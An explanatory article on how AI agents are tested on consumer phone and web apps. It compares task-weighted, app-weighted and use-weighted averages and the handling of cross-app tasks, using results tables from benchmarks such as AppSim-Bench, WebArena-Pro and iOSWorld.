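# Per-Application Results and Suite Averages in Tests of AI Agents on Consumer Apps

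## How AI agents are tested on consumer apps

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, choosing each step after seeing the result of the previous one. On a phone or in a web browser, an agent can order a meal, book a hotel room or send a message by tapping, typing and scrolling as a person would. Researchers measure how well agents do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Benchmarks usually report a suite average, which is the success rate across all tasks and apps. Some also report an application score, which is the success rate on one app's tasks.

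### A food order from instruction to verdict

A model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot tap a screen by itself. Software called a harness shows the model the screen and carries out the actions it outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, therefore treats an agent under test as the harness and the model together. The same model in a different harness counts as a different agent in a test.

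An invented example of a task for a food-delivery app is "Order two portions of vegetable dumplings from Golden Wok to my home address." Besides the instruction, the task needs a starting state for the app and a condition that defines success. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests smartphone agents on apps that include the delivery services Ele.me and Uber Eats, and it puts every task through the same procedure. The dumpling order would go through it as follows.

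Before the agent starts, the testers clear the app, load the task's starting state and erase the agent's history. For the dumpling order, that state might be an empty cart, a saved home address and a Golden Wok menu with set prices. Without the reset, noodles that the previous agent left in the cart could end up in the next agent's order.

The agent then works in a loop. At each step, the harness sends the model the instruction, a screenshot and a short written history of the actions so far. For the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, Feng and colleagues adapted M3A, an existing harness for Android phones. It adds a second copy of the screenshot with numbered boxes around buttons and text fields, so the model can refer to them by number. The model replies with a reason and a single action, such as opening the food app, tapping box 12 or typing "Golden Wok" into the search field. The harness carries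 out the action and sends a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model declares the task complete or infeasible, or after 50 steps.

Finally, a program checks whether the agent succeeded. The benchmark's version of Ele.me logs taps and the state of each order, and the program compares the final state with the goal. For the dumplings, it would look for an order from Golden Wok with two portions of the right dish, going to the home address. The agent scores 1 if all of these are correct and 0 otherwise. An agent that fills the cart correctly but stops one tap short of placing the order scores 0, the same as an agent that never opened the app. The route doesn't affect the score, so an agent may search for the restaurant or browse to it. Some earlier benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a recorded human route and failed agents that reached the same result in another valid way.

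The agent's own account of what it did does not count in a check of this kind. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also describes a flight-booking test in which the check was arguably at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the policy and came up with a better solution for the user than the test allowed for. A pass means the agent met the test's written condition, which is usually, but not always, what a customer would want.

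Some tasks ask for information and leave the app unchanged. In one, the agent must find the cheapest electronics item in an Amazon cart and report its name and price. In a successful eight-step run, the agent opened the cart, scrolled through all 12 items and answered with a loudspeaker at $199.99, which matched the stored answer. Other tasks require both a change in the app and a correct answer. Because agents phrase their answers freely, a separate program first extracts the name or number from the reply. Feng and colleagues checked 3,933 of these extractions against the original replies by hand and found no errors, so extraction probably adds little noise to the scores.

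### Live apps, open-source apps and simulated copies

The live app, with real restaurants and couriers, is the most realistic place to test the dumpling order, but it is also the hardest place to repeat a test, because recommendations, advertisements, account history and page loading all change between runs. Feng and colleagues show that the same search box can offer different suggestions in different environments, and that items in a shopping cart can be available in one environment and unavailable in another. Two agents that receive the same instruction may therefore face different tasks. In *REAL*, a benchmark for web agents, Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025) add that agents on live sites can spend real money, and that testers cannot make a live shop run out of stock on demand to see how an agent responds. Commercial services also do not open their order databases to outsiders, so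 a person or a second AI model has to judge success from the screen.

Open-source apps remove most of these obstacles because anyone can install a fixed version, reset it and read its stored data. But the open-source and built-in apps in existing benchmarks differ substantially from the commercial services that people use every day, so a good score on them is weak evidence that an agent can order dinner through a delivery service.

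As a compromise, testers build a simulated copy of a delivery or travel app, with similar screens and invented data, and control everything behind the screen. Every agent starts from the same menu at the same prices, and the testers can check the order record directly. If one agent passes and another fails, a change in the app cannot be the reason. A model can still act differently on two attempts at the same task, so Anthropic advises several attempts per task. Feng and colleagues instead set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero. This reduces the variation but may not remove it.

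REAL, by Garg and colleagues, tests agents with 112 tasks on replicas of 11 well-known websites. DashDish, the copy of DoorDash, lets an agent browse restaurants, customise dishes and place an order. Prices, stock, messages, dates and time zones are fixed. The site keeps its state in the browser's own storage, and a tester resets it by visiting an address that ends in "/clear". After an ordering task, a program compares the storage before and after the run, and the agent passes only if every expected entry matches exactly. This comparison catches a mistake that Garg and colleagues describe on their Amazon replica, where an agent told to buy two items put only one in the cart, checked out and treated the task as done. For tasks that require finding information, a language model grades the answer against a written rubric.

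The best agent passed 41% of REAL's tasks in April 2025, but that figure is out of date. A table on Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page, which covers 233 items and 44 systems, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 first at about 75%. It also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning twice, at 41% and 72%, so the test conditions must have differed. The two runs may have used different task sets, since AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*, the software kit for running the benchmark, contains two versions. They may also have used different settings, because the kit lets the tester choose how many steps the model may take and whether it sees a screenshot, the page's code or a structured list of the page's elements. Missing results are another possible cause, as the Stanford table allows for tasks on which a system has no result. A REAL score is therefore hard to interpret without its task version and harness.

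Copies are also less realistic than the apps they imitate. Those in AppSim-Bench contain only the features that the tasks need. They lack live feeds, network delays and the long personal history that clutters a real account. Feng and colleagues asked seven people to tell matched screenshots of the real and simulated apps apart. In 510 judgments, people picked the real app about 44% of the time, picked the copy about 10% of the time and were undecided in the rest. The copies look convincing, but when people did choose, they were right about four times in five.

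Simulated copies also leave out some of the app's pages, which may inflate scores. An agent that strays from its task in a copy reaches a notice that the page is under development, which may alert it to its mistake. The real app would show no such notice. To estimate the largest effect this could have, Feng and colleagues replayed 654 runs by three agents on six apps. In 4.3% of them, the agent had met such a notice and still succeeded. Even if all of those successes depended on the notice, which is unlikely, scores would fall by only a few points. Simulated copies seem sound enough for comparing agents with each other, but Feng and colleagues call for real-world studies to determine how often the same agents would succeed in the live app.

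### Where testing stands

By November 2026, the best agents passed more than half the tasks in *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026). This broad new test has 300 tasks on 20 web applications that the testers host themselves. The applications imitate consumer services such as Spotify, Airbnb and Google Flights, along with workplace software such as Slack and Salesforce. There are 204 tasks that stay within one application and 96 cross-app tasks that need two or more, such as reading a customer-support ticket in one application and writing a summary of it in another. Each task starts in a fresh copy of the application with the same stored data, and the agent can take up to 50 browser actions. To pass, it must meet every item on a short list of written criteria. Programs check the criteria where they can, and a language model judges the rest.

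GPT 6.1 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Claude Opus 5.5, in Anthropic's Claude Code, tied for the best overall score at 62.3% (187 of 300 tasks), although their results differ by type of application. Kimi 3.1 Pro, an open-source model, followed at 60.7% in the OpenCode harness. An abstract of *WebArena-Pro* from earlier in 2026, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, gave a best score of only 37.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

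Some of that rise comes from newer models and some from the harnesses. In the November results, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 30.3% in a generic browser harness and 48.0% in OpenCode. This comparison is imperfect because the generic harness gave the model sound and video directly, while OpenCode gave it transcripts and still frames. Kerboua and colleagues warn that differences between their agents cannot in general be attributed to the model or the harness alone.

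### AppSim-Bench and its four leaders

AppSim-Bench is useful because Feng and colleagues publish every agent's score on every app and wrote an average of about 33 tasks per app, compared with about 10 per site in REAL. Its scores don't show what the best agents can do now, because it dates from September 2026 and its models are older than the leaders on WebArena-Pro.

The benchmark has 557 tasks on 17 simulated apps. Nine are copies of Chinese apps, including WeChat, the shopping app JD and the travel app Ctrip, and eight are copies of English-language apps such as Amazon, Booking.com, WhatsApp and Spotify. Each app has 16 to 40 tasks. The researchers collected examples of phone use from 15 volunteers and rewrote them as unambiguous instructions. About half the tasks take a person five steps or fewer, and about a quarter take eleven or more.

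Coding agents wrote the first version of each app from human specifications, and developers corrected it by hand. The Uber Eats copy went through 23 rounds of correction across ten pages. Reviewers tested the checks that judge whether a task succeeded by completing tasks correctly and by failing them on purpose, and found no errors in the checks' results.

Nineteen agents took the test, and each received one pass-or-fail score per task. Fifteen ran on general-purpose models, and four were systems with special training for operating screens. The four best totals were almost the same:

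| Model | Tasks passed, of 557 | Suite average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 280 | 50.27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 278 | 49.91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 277 | 49.73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 276 | 49.55% |

The first-place agent passed only four more tasks than the fourth-place agent. The fifth agent, which runs on the model Doubao-Seed-1.6, passed 218 tasks and trails the group by ten percentage points. The top four all ran in the same adapted M3A harness, so harness differences cannot create or hide gaps between them. Anyone choosing a model from the suite average alone would consider these four tied and decide by price or speed.

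The totals do not show which tasks each model passed. At least one agent solved 398 of the tasks, and none solved the other 159. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 280 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 277, so the two must have at least 159 passes in common. But their results could differ on as many as 239 tasks, over two-fifths of the benchmark. Those differences might be spread evenly over the 17 apps or concentrated in a few, with one model dependable for food orders and another for hotel bookings. The totals therefore do not show whether the four models are interchangeable on every app or only on average.

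## How suite averages and application scores are calculated

An application score is the fraction of an app's tasks that an agent passes. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 16 WeChat tasks in AppSim-Bench, so its WeChat score is 11 ÷ 16, or 68.75%. Combining 17 such scores into one suite average requires choosing how much each app counts. This choice varies between benchmarks, as does the treatment of tasks that use several apps. Either choice can change which agent ranks first, even when the task results stay the same.

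### Three ways to average

Suppose a benchmark covers A apps. For each app a, let nₐ be the number of tasks, xₐ the number that the agent passed, and sₐ = xₐ ÷ nₐ the application score. Let uₐ be the share of a person's requests that go to that app, so the shares add up to 1. Σ stands for a sum over all apps.

| Average | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task-weighted | Σxₐ ÷ Σnₐ | How often does the agent pass a task picked at random from the whole benchmark? |
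| App-weighted | Σsₐ ÷ A | What is the agent's average score per app, whatever the number of tasks in each? |
| Use-weighted | Σuₐsₐ | How often would the agent pass the requests of a person who uses the apps in these proportions? |

Machine-learning papers often call the task-weighted average a micro-average and the app-weighted average a macro-average. The headline figure in AppSim-Bench is a task-weighted average, which Feng and colleagues calculate by dividing the number of passes by 557.

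The first two formulas are special cases of the third. A task-weighted average describes the results a person would get if their requests matched the benchmark's mix of tasks. For AppSim-Bench, that person would send 7.2% of requests to WhatsApp (40 of 557 tasks) and 2.9% to WeChat (16 of 557). These shares reflect how many tasks the researchers wrote for each app, and there is no reason to expect them to match anyone's phone use. An app-weighted average gives every app a weight of 5.9%. Equal weights are no more realistic, but they do not change when a benchmark's developers add 20 more tasks to one app.

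A use-weighted average comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, and it can rank different agents first for different people. For example, two hypothetical users might need an agent only for the delivery service Ele.me, the travel app Ctrip and WeChat. One sends half of all requests to Ele.me and a quarter to each of the others. Based on the AppSim-Bench scores, Claude Opus 4.7 would complete 69.9% of this person's requests and Gemini 3 Pro 67.1%. The other user sends half to Ctrip and a quarter to each of the others. For this person, Gemini 3 Pro would lead by 72.6% to 68.2%. Each of the benchmark's four leading models has the best score on at least one app, so each would rank first under some pattern of use.

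The weights in an average score need a justification from outside the benchmark, such as records of what people ask agents to do. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for workplace tasks, lists scores weighted by importance, time or price. It recommends that anyone who publishes such a score state where the weights come from, at what level they apply and how the score is normalised.

Uneven weights also make a score depend on less evidence. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a weight-equivalent count, 1 ÷ Σw², where the weights w add up to 1. With 17 equally weighted apps, the count is 17. For either of the two invented users, it is 1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), or about 2.7 apps. A change in the result of one WeChat task would move either user's score by 1.6 percentage points and the task-weighted average by 0.2 points.

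Zhang and colleagues also found a case in which unequal weights made a benchmark less accurate. They asked AI agents to design small, cheap benchmarks that would reproduce how established benchmarks score models. An agent running on Grok 4.7 chose its question weights by fitting them to the results of three models. In one of its three subject areas, six of 20 questions received 94% of the weight. When the researchers replaced the fitted weights with equal ones and kept every answer the same, the design's overall agreement with the established benchmarks rose from 22 to 37 on a scale where 100 is exact agreement. Weights fitted to a few models' results may not work well for other models.

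### The AppSim-Bench leaders under both averages

Feng and colleagues publish application scores as percentages. Multiplying each percentage by the app's number of tasks gives the number of passes. The table lists the apps from most to fewest tasks.

| App | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (shopping) | 40 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
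| Ele.me (food delivery) | 40 | 29 | 22 | 26 | 22 |
| Instagram (social media) | 40 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 11 |
| JD (shopping) | 40 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 24 |
| Spotify (music) | 40 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| WhatsApp (messaging) | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| NetEase Cloud Music (music) | 39 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| Ctrip (travel) | 35 | 23 | 27 | 25 | 28 |
| YouTube (video) | 35 | 23 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Uber Eats (food delivery) | 34 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
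| Bilibili (video) | 30 | 19 | 24 | 27 | 22 |
| RedNote (social media) | 29 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Amap (navigation) | 28 | 22 | 19 | 15 | 16 |
| Tencent Meeting (video calls) | 26 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Booking.com (travel) | 25 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Zoom (video calls) | 20 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| WeChat (messaging) | 16 | 11 | 13 | 7 | 11 |
| **Total passes** | **557** | **280** | **278** | **277** | **276** |
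| **Task-weighted average** | | **50.3%** | **49.9%** | **49.7%** | **49.6%** |
| **App-weighted average** | | **51.8%** | **52.3%** | **49.8%** | **51.6%** |

The task-weighted average is the sum of a model's column divided by 557. The app-weighted average is the mean of the model's 17 app scores, each expressed as a percentage of that app's tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest task-weighted average, but Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than it on the app-weighted average, and GPT-5.5 drops from third place to fourth.

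The leader changes mostly because of the three smallest apps. WeChat, Zoom and Booking.com have 61 tasks in total, or 11% of the benchmark, but they make up 18% of the app-weighted average because they are three of the 17 apps. Gemini 3 Pro passed 40 of those tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 34. On the other 14 apps, Claude Opus 4.7 leads by 246 passes to 238. In the app-weighted average, the three small apps give Gemini 3 Pro a 1.7-point lead, which the other apps reduce by 1.2 points to about half a point.

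Claude Opus 4.7 leads by 0.4 points on one average, and Gemini 3 Pro leads by 0.5 points on the other. Neither lead means much, because testing on a limited number of tasks gives each score a sampling error of typically about two points. A reader who sees only one ranking could easily mistake its first place for a real advantage. The change of leader is better evidence that the four models are tied overall than that either leader is the best.

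The table also shows why the app-weighted average is higher than the task-weighted average for three of the four models and almost the same for GPT-5.5. WhatsApp and Spotify, two of the apps with the most tasks (80 between them), are among the hardest, so they lower the task-weighted average more than the app-weighted one. The task-weighted average minus the app-weighted average equals the covariance between the number of tasks and the application score, divided by the average number of tasks per app. The two averages are equal if every app has the same number of tasks, or if the number of tasks and the application score are uncorrelated.

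### Equal weight at which level?

Apps often belong to larger groups, such as shopping or travel, so "equal weight" can mean equal weight for each task, each app or each group. In AppSim-Bench, Feng and colleagues report separate averages for the Chinese and English-language apps and state that both give each task equal weight. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 60.1% on the Chinese apps and 40.2% on the English-language ones. Because tasks are weighted equally, a reader can combine the two scores by multiplying the Chinese score by its 283 tasks and the English-language score by its 274, adding the results and dividing by 557.

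Zhang and colleagues calculated their results at two levels, and the leader changed. They compared each agent-designed benchmark with 14 established ones, of which six test coding, five test office-type work and three test reasoning. Each comparison produced an agreement score, which can fall below zero when the designed benchmark orders models the wrong way round. The two best designs came from agents running on Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra:

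| Designing model | Coding (6 benchmarks) | Office-type work (5) | Reasoning (3) | Equal weight per benchmark | Equal weight per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 22.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −2.7 | 40.1 | 38.3 | 21.4 | 25.2 |

When each benchmark has equal weight, coding makes up six-fourteenths (43%) of the total, and GPT-6 Astra's poor coding result puts it behind. If each domain has equal weight instead, coding makes up a third, and GPT-6 Astra leads by four points. Zhang and colleagues describe these as answers to different questions and use equal weight per benchmark for their main ranking. The table compares the two weightings on 12 of the 13 tested models. Including the 13th changes the leader in the main ranking too, putting GPT-6 Astra narrowly ahead by 22.8 to 22.6.

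The same thing can happen with consumer apps. In a benchmark with six shopping apps and one messaging app, shopping makes up six-sevenths of an app-weighted average. If the apps represent kinds of errand, it may be better to average within each kind first, but the app is the right level for someone who wants to know about particular products. Evaluators should choose the level before they see the results, because afterwards they can pick the one at which a favoured model wins.

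### Tasks that use more than one app

The calculations so far assume that every task belongs to one app. This holds in AppSim-Bench, where Feng and colleagues leave cross-app tasks to future work, so the task counts in its rows add up to 557. But many errands on a phone involve several apps, and newer benchmarks include such tasks.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built largely around errands that span several apps. Its 26 iPhone apps share the data of one fictional person, Jordan Avery, so a food order in QuickBite, a copy of DoorDash, also produces a charge in the banking app and a receipt in the email app. In one task, the agent must check Jordan's latest Chipotle order, find the matching charge and receipt, and write down any price difference in Notes. This task uses four apps, and none of them is clearly the one being tested.

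Of the 133 tasks in iOSWorld, 60 are multi-app tasks, which use between two and eight apps. Another 46 are memory tasks, which require the agent to infer a habit or preference from Jordan's data, such as a usual running route. Memory tasks use an average of 4.4 apps, though a few need only one. The remaining 27 are single-app tasks, about one for each of the 26 apps. Jang and colleagues started with 175 candidate tasks and removed only single-app tasks, to get broad coverage with little duplication. This makes sense for a test of errands across a whole phone, but it leaves very little evidence about any one app.

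WebArena-Pro has a smaller share of cross-app tasks, at 96 of 300. Kerboua and colleagues report these tasks in a separate column. In another table, they break down results by domain, such as communication or travel, and assign each task to exactly one of six domains, so the domain counts add up to 300. A task such as summarising a support ticket in a notes application involves two domains but counts in only one. A domain's score therefore depends partly on which application determines where such tasks are counted.

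There are four other common ways to treat a cross-app task. An invented benchmark shows how they differ. It has ten tasks for a food app, ten for a messaging app, and four that need both, such as ordering dinner and then texting a friend the arrival time. An agent passes eight of the food tasks, six of the messaging tasks, and one of the cross-app tasks, for a total of 15 out of 24, or 62.5%.

| Rule for the four cross-app tasks | Food app | Messaging app | Cross-app row | Sum of the rows |
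|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | none | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Count them under every app | 9 of 14 (64%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | none | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Split them between the apps | 8.5 of 12 (71%) | 6.5 of 12 (54%) | none | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Give them a separate row | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |

The food app's score ranges from 64% to 80% depending on how the benchmark counts cross-app tasks, even though the agent did the same things each time. The rows add up to the true total only if the benchmark splits those tasks between apps or gives them their own row.

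Leaving out tasks that involve more than one app gives the clearest application scores, because every failure in a row happened during a task for that app alone, but the rows no longer describe the whole benchmark. If its developers still publish 62.5% as the suite average, readers cannot reproduce that figure from the two rows, which average 70%.

This rule can also change a ranking. Kerboua and colleagues' percentages convert to these counts for the three best agents on WebArena-Pro:

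| Model | Single-site tasks passed, of 204 | Cross-site tasks passed, of 96 | All tasks passed, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 137 | 50 | 187 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 134 | 53 | 187 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 135 | 47 | 182 |

Excluding the cross-site tasks would break the tie for first place. GPT 6.1 Sol would lead alone, and Claude Opus 5.5 would drop to third, behind Kimi 3.1 Pro. Gaps of one to three tasks are well within sampling error, so the new order shows that the rankings are sensitive to the rule, but it isn't evidence that one model is better than another.

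**Counting a task under every app it uses** gives each app more tasks, which helps when few tasks use only one app. Jang and colleagues do this in their table of Claude Opus 4.6's results by app. The benchmark has only 133 tasks, but the average task uses 3.6 apps, so the table's 26 rows add up to 477 tasks. The passes in those rows add up to 197, or 41% of 477, whereas the agent's suite average is 52%, because it passed 69 of the 133 tasks.

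The missing 11 points come from double counting. A task that uses five apps enters the table five times, and tasks with many apps fail more often. The counts imply that the tasks this agent passed used 2.9 apps on average and the ones it failed used 4.4, so failures appear in more rows on average than passes. Averaging the rows therefore underestimates overall performance, as does an equal average of the 26 application scores, which is also about 41%.

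The rule also lowers the scores of apps where nothing went wrong. In one iOSWorld run, an agent had to order food in QuickBite and then post an update in TeamChat, a copy of Slack. It got stuck on a payment control at the checkout, used up its 50 steps and never opened TeamChat. Because the run is counted under every app in the task, it counts as a failure for TeamChat. The lowest-scoring apps in the table may be hard to use, or they may appear in long tasks that fail in another app.

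**Splitting a task** among its apps avoids the double counting. If a task uses k apps, each app receives 1/k of a task and, if the agent passes, 1/k of a pass, so the rows always add up to the total. For iOSWorld, each app would average the equivalent of about five tasks (133 ÷ 26). But TeamChat would still receive half of the failure at the QuickBite checkout.

A fairer split would score each app by what the agent achieved in it, which requires more than one result per task. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for desktop agents on Apple computers, comes close by dividing each of its 140 multi-app tasks into two to seven checkpoints. An agent that reaches three of four checkpoints scores 0.75. Each checkpoint is labeled with the ability it tests, such as file operations or checking an app's state. If each were also labeled with an app, a failed payment would lower the food app's score but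 not the messaging app's. However, these scores would be rates of completed steps, which aren't comparable with rates of completed tasks.

Putting cross-app tasks in a separate row keeps them out of the individual application scores, keeps the total correct, and shows how much harder they are. *MAS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for phone agents, has separate tables for 92 single-app and 47 cross-app tasks. T3A, a baseline agent, passed 51.1% of the single-app tasks and 34.0% of the cross-app ones. Part of the gap probably comes from task length, since a person needs about nine steps for an average single-app task and about 18 for a cross-app one. Weighted by number of tasks, T3A's two results combine to 45.3%.

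A suite average also depends on the weight given to tasks that span several applications. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of whether models or harnesses cause agents' failures, describes the total score of VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday services, as an equal average of four groups: delivery, in-store services, online travel and cross-domain tasks. The cross-domain tasks therefore count for a quarter of the total, however many there are. If WebArena-Pro gave its single-site and cross-site results equal weight, Claude Opus 5.5 would lead by 60.4% to 59.6% instead of tying for first place.

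A separate row for multi-app tasks seems the best default for comparing agents app by app, because it keeps each application score tied to one app and loses no tasks. Splitting is a reasonable second choice if readers need every task to appear under some app. Neither rule can make up for missing tasks, though. In iOSWorld, a separate row for the multi-app and memory tasks would leave most apps with a single task, so each of those apps would score either 0% or 100%.

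### The case for a single average

There is a case for publishing one number, because every table of application scores depends on so many choices. A task-weighted average uses every result once, needs no rule for cross-app tasks and has a much smaller sampling error than the score for any one app. It also leaves less room for selective reporting, since a company that can choose among 17 application scores will usually find one on which its model looks good.

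*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examines how well a ranking holds when the test changes. It covers eight benchmarks in areas such as coding, web browsing and customer service, with 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga repeatedly set some agents aside, used the other agents' results to choose a small subset of tasks, and then predicted how the excluded agents would do on the full benchmark.

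Ndzomga used Spearman's ρ to measure how well the order of the agents was predicted, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and R² to measure how well their actual scores were predicted, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average score for every agent.

| Agents set aside | Order (ρ) | Scores (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent from the same harness | 0.96 | 0.89 |
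| One agent from any harness | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All agents from one harness | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Agents that appeared later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

In the harder tests, the order of the agents stayed almost as predictable, but predictions of their scores became much worse. With an unfamiliar harness, about 90% of pairs of agents were still ranked correctly. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods Ndzomga tried, ρ lies between 0.85 and 0.91 and R² between 0.46 and 0.74, so the order is still more predictable than the scores.

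This happens because many changes to a test affect all agents in a similar way. If a better harness adds ten points to every agent's score, their order stays the same. Ndzomga concludes that benchmarks are more trustworthy for ranking agents than for measuring how capable they are, and that routine rankings do not need the full set of tasks. Ndzomga recommends keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, since a task that all agents pass or all fail does not help rank them. On a benchmark of airline customer service, 28 of 50 tasks were enough for a ρ of 0.96 with an unfamiliar harness. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, 95 of 300 tasks gave a ρ of 0.91.

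But the choice of tasks matters. Random subsets of Online Mind2Web of the same size averaged only 0.81, and the worst fell to 0.54. Ndzomga also warns that a large jump in capability can make an old selection of tasks useless, and that five to ten agents must first take the full test.

For someone choosing between shopping or travel agents, this evidence supports using a single average as a first filter. The average can separate the AppSim-Bench leaders from an agent that trails them by ten points. It is much less useful for ranking the four leaders, because ρ can be high across dozens of agents even when many agents with similar scores swap places. It also does not show that the overall order holds within each app. The usual reason for trusting the order is that a harness moves all agents by the same amount, which is not true if it helps one model with maps and another with menus. Shortening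 the test makes this harder to check, because it removes tasks from apps that may have only 16.

A benchmark can support both a suite average and application scores by publishing the result of every task. Ndzomga asks for a single file with one row for each agent and task, listing the outcome, model, harness and date. If the file also listed the apps each task uses, readers could calculate any of the three averages and apply whichever cross-app rule fits their question.

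## What a suite average hides

A suite average hides two sources of variation in application scores. Some apps are harder than others for agents in general (application difficulty), and the differences between models can change from app to app (a model-by-application interaction). Only an interaction can change which model a person should choose.

### Difficulty and interaction

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks on a shopping app and a messaging app. Model A passes 60% of all tasks and Model B passes 50%. Both of these invented sets of results fit those averages:

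| | Shopping | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty only:** Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Model A's lead | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| **With an interaction:** Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model A's lead | 30 points | −10 points | 10 points |

In the first set, both models score 40 points lower on messaging, and Model A leads by 10 points on each app. Model A is still the better choice for someone who only sends messages, although its 40% success rate may be a reason not to use an agent at all. In the second set, Model B is the better choice for the same person.

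A simple formula separates the two effects. The score of model m on app a is

sₘₐ = μ + strengthₘ + difficultyₐ + interactionₘₐ

where μ is the overall mean, strength depends only on the model and difficulty depends only on the app. The interaction is whatever remains. With two models and two apps, its size is the difference between the two leads, which is 10 − 10 = 0 points in the first set and 30 − (−10) = 40 points in the second.

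An interaction changes which model is the better choice only if the lead changes sign between apps. If Model B scored 60% on shopping and 40% on messaging, Model A's lead would fall from 20 points to zero, but Model B would never be ahead. When the lead does change sign, the choice changes only if the person uses the second app enough. For someone who sends a share u of their requests to the messaging app, Model A's lead in the second set is 30(1 − u) − 10u = 30 − 40u points, so Model B is the better choice only if messaging makes up more than 75% of requests.

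Whether a model's lead differs between apps can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model scores 95% against a rival's 90% on an easy app and 50% against 32% on a hard one. Its lead grows from 5 points to 18, but its odds of passing are about twice its rival's on both apps. If a different model leads on each app, that difference appears on any scale that keeps the scores in order.

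AppSim-Bench has apparent examples of both effects. WhatsApp is hard for all four of the benchmark's leading models. Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 22 tasks to 15 on the navigation app Amap but lost by 19 to 27 on the video app Bilibili. That looks like an interaction, but each app has only about 30 tasks, so chance could explain much of the difference.

### The argument for reporting each app

The argument for application scores has four premises:

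1. People would use an agent mainly on a few apps.
2. The gap between two models changes from app to app.
3. These changes are stable, so they would appear again with new tasks and new runs.
4. The suite average does not predict them.

If all four premises are true, people should choose a model by its scores on the apps they use. The argument needs every premise. Someone who spreads requests evenly over many apps will get roughly the average result. If the gap between models is the same on every app, the average already identifies the better model. If the gaps are unstable, the table of per-app scores is misleading, and it is redundant if readers could predict the gaps without it.

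### How many apps a person relies on

The first premise is plausible, but the benchmarks offer little evidence for it. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked participants which websites they regularly use and what tasks they would do there, which yielded 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. This shows that the group uses many sites, but not how one person divides requests among them. Requests to an agent may also differ from ordinary use, since someone who shops online every day without an agent might delegate only travel bookings.

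The premise that a person's mix of apps differs from the benchmark's is weaker and much safer, but it also supports less. In the invented example, a person with 60% messaging has a different mix from the benchmark and should still choose Model A.

### Gaps that change from site to site

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of per-site results. Its benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks, 180 on each of 10 simulated websites. In a typical shopping task, the agent must find the only bag below a certain price and above a certain rating. Many tasks also include near-matches that look right in the search results and can be ruled out only from their own product pages.

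Six agents took the test. Three run on small models trained to operate screens: Microsoft's Fara, Alibaba's GUI-Owl and ByteDance's UI-TARS. The other three use the larger Qwen3.5-122B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent passed.

| Site | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5 | Fara | GUI-Owl | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 91.7 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 71.1 |
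| Calendar | 79.4 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 18.9 |
| Shopping | 82.8 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 37.8 | 12.8 | 16.7 |
| Accommodation | 87.2 | 88.3 | 53.9 | 31.1 | 11.7 | 8.9 |
| Food delivery | 86.1 | 81.1 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 |
| Housing | 79.4 | 66.7 | 25.6 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 27.2 |
| Coding questions | 77.8 | 79.4 | 63.9 | 37.2 | 50.6 | 46.1 |
| Code repository | 91.1 | 88.3 | 65.6 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
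| Job network | 84.4 | 91.1 | 66.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 48.3 |
| Team chat | 93.3 | 90.0 | 63.9 | 26.1 | 33.9 | 31.1 |
| **Suite average** | **85.3** | **82.7** | **58.2** | **35.7** | **34.4** | **37.1** |

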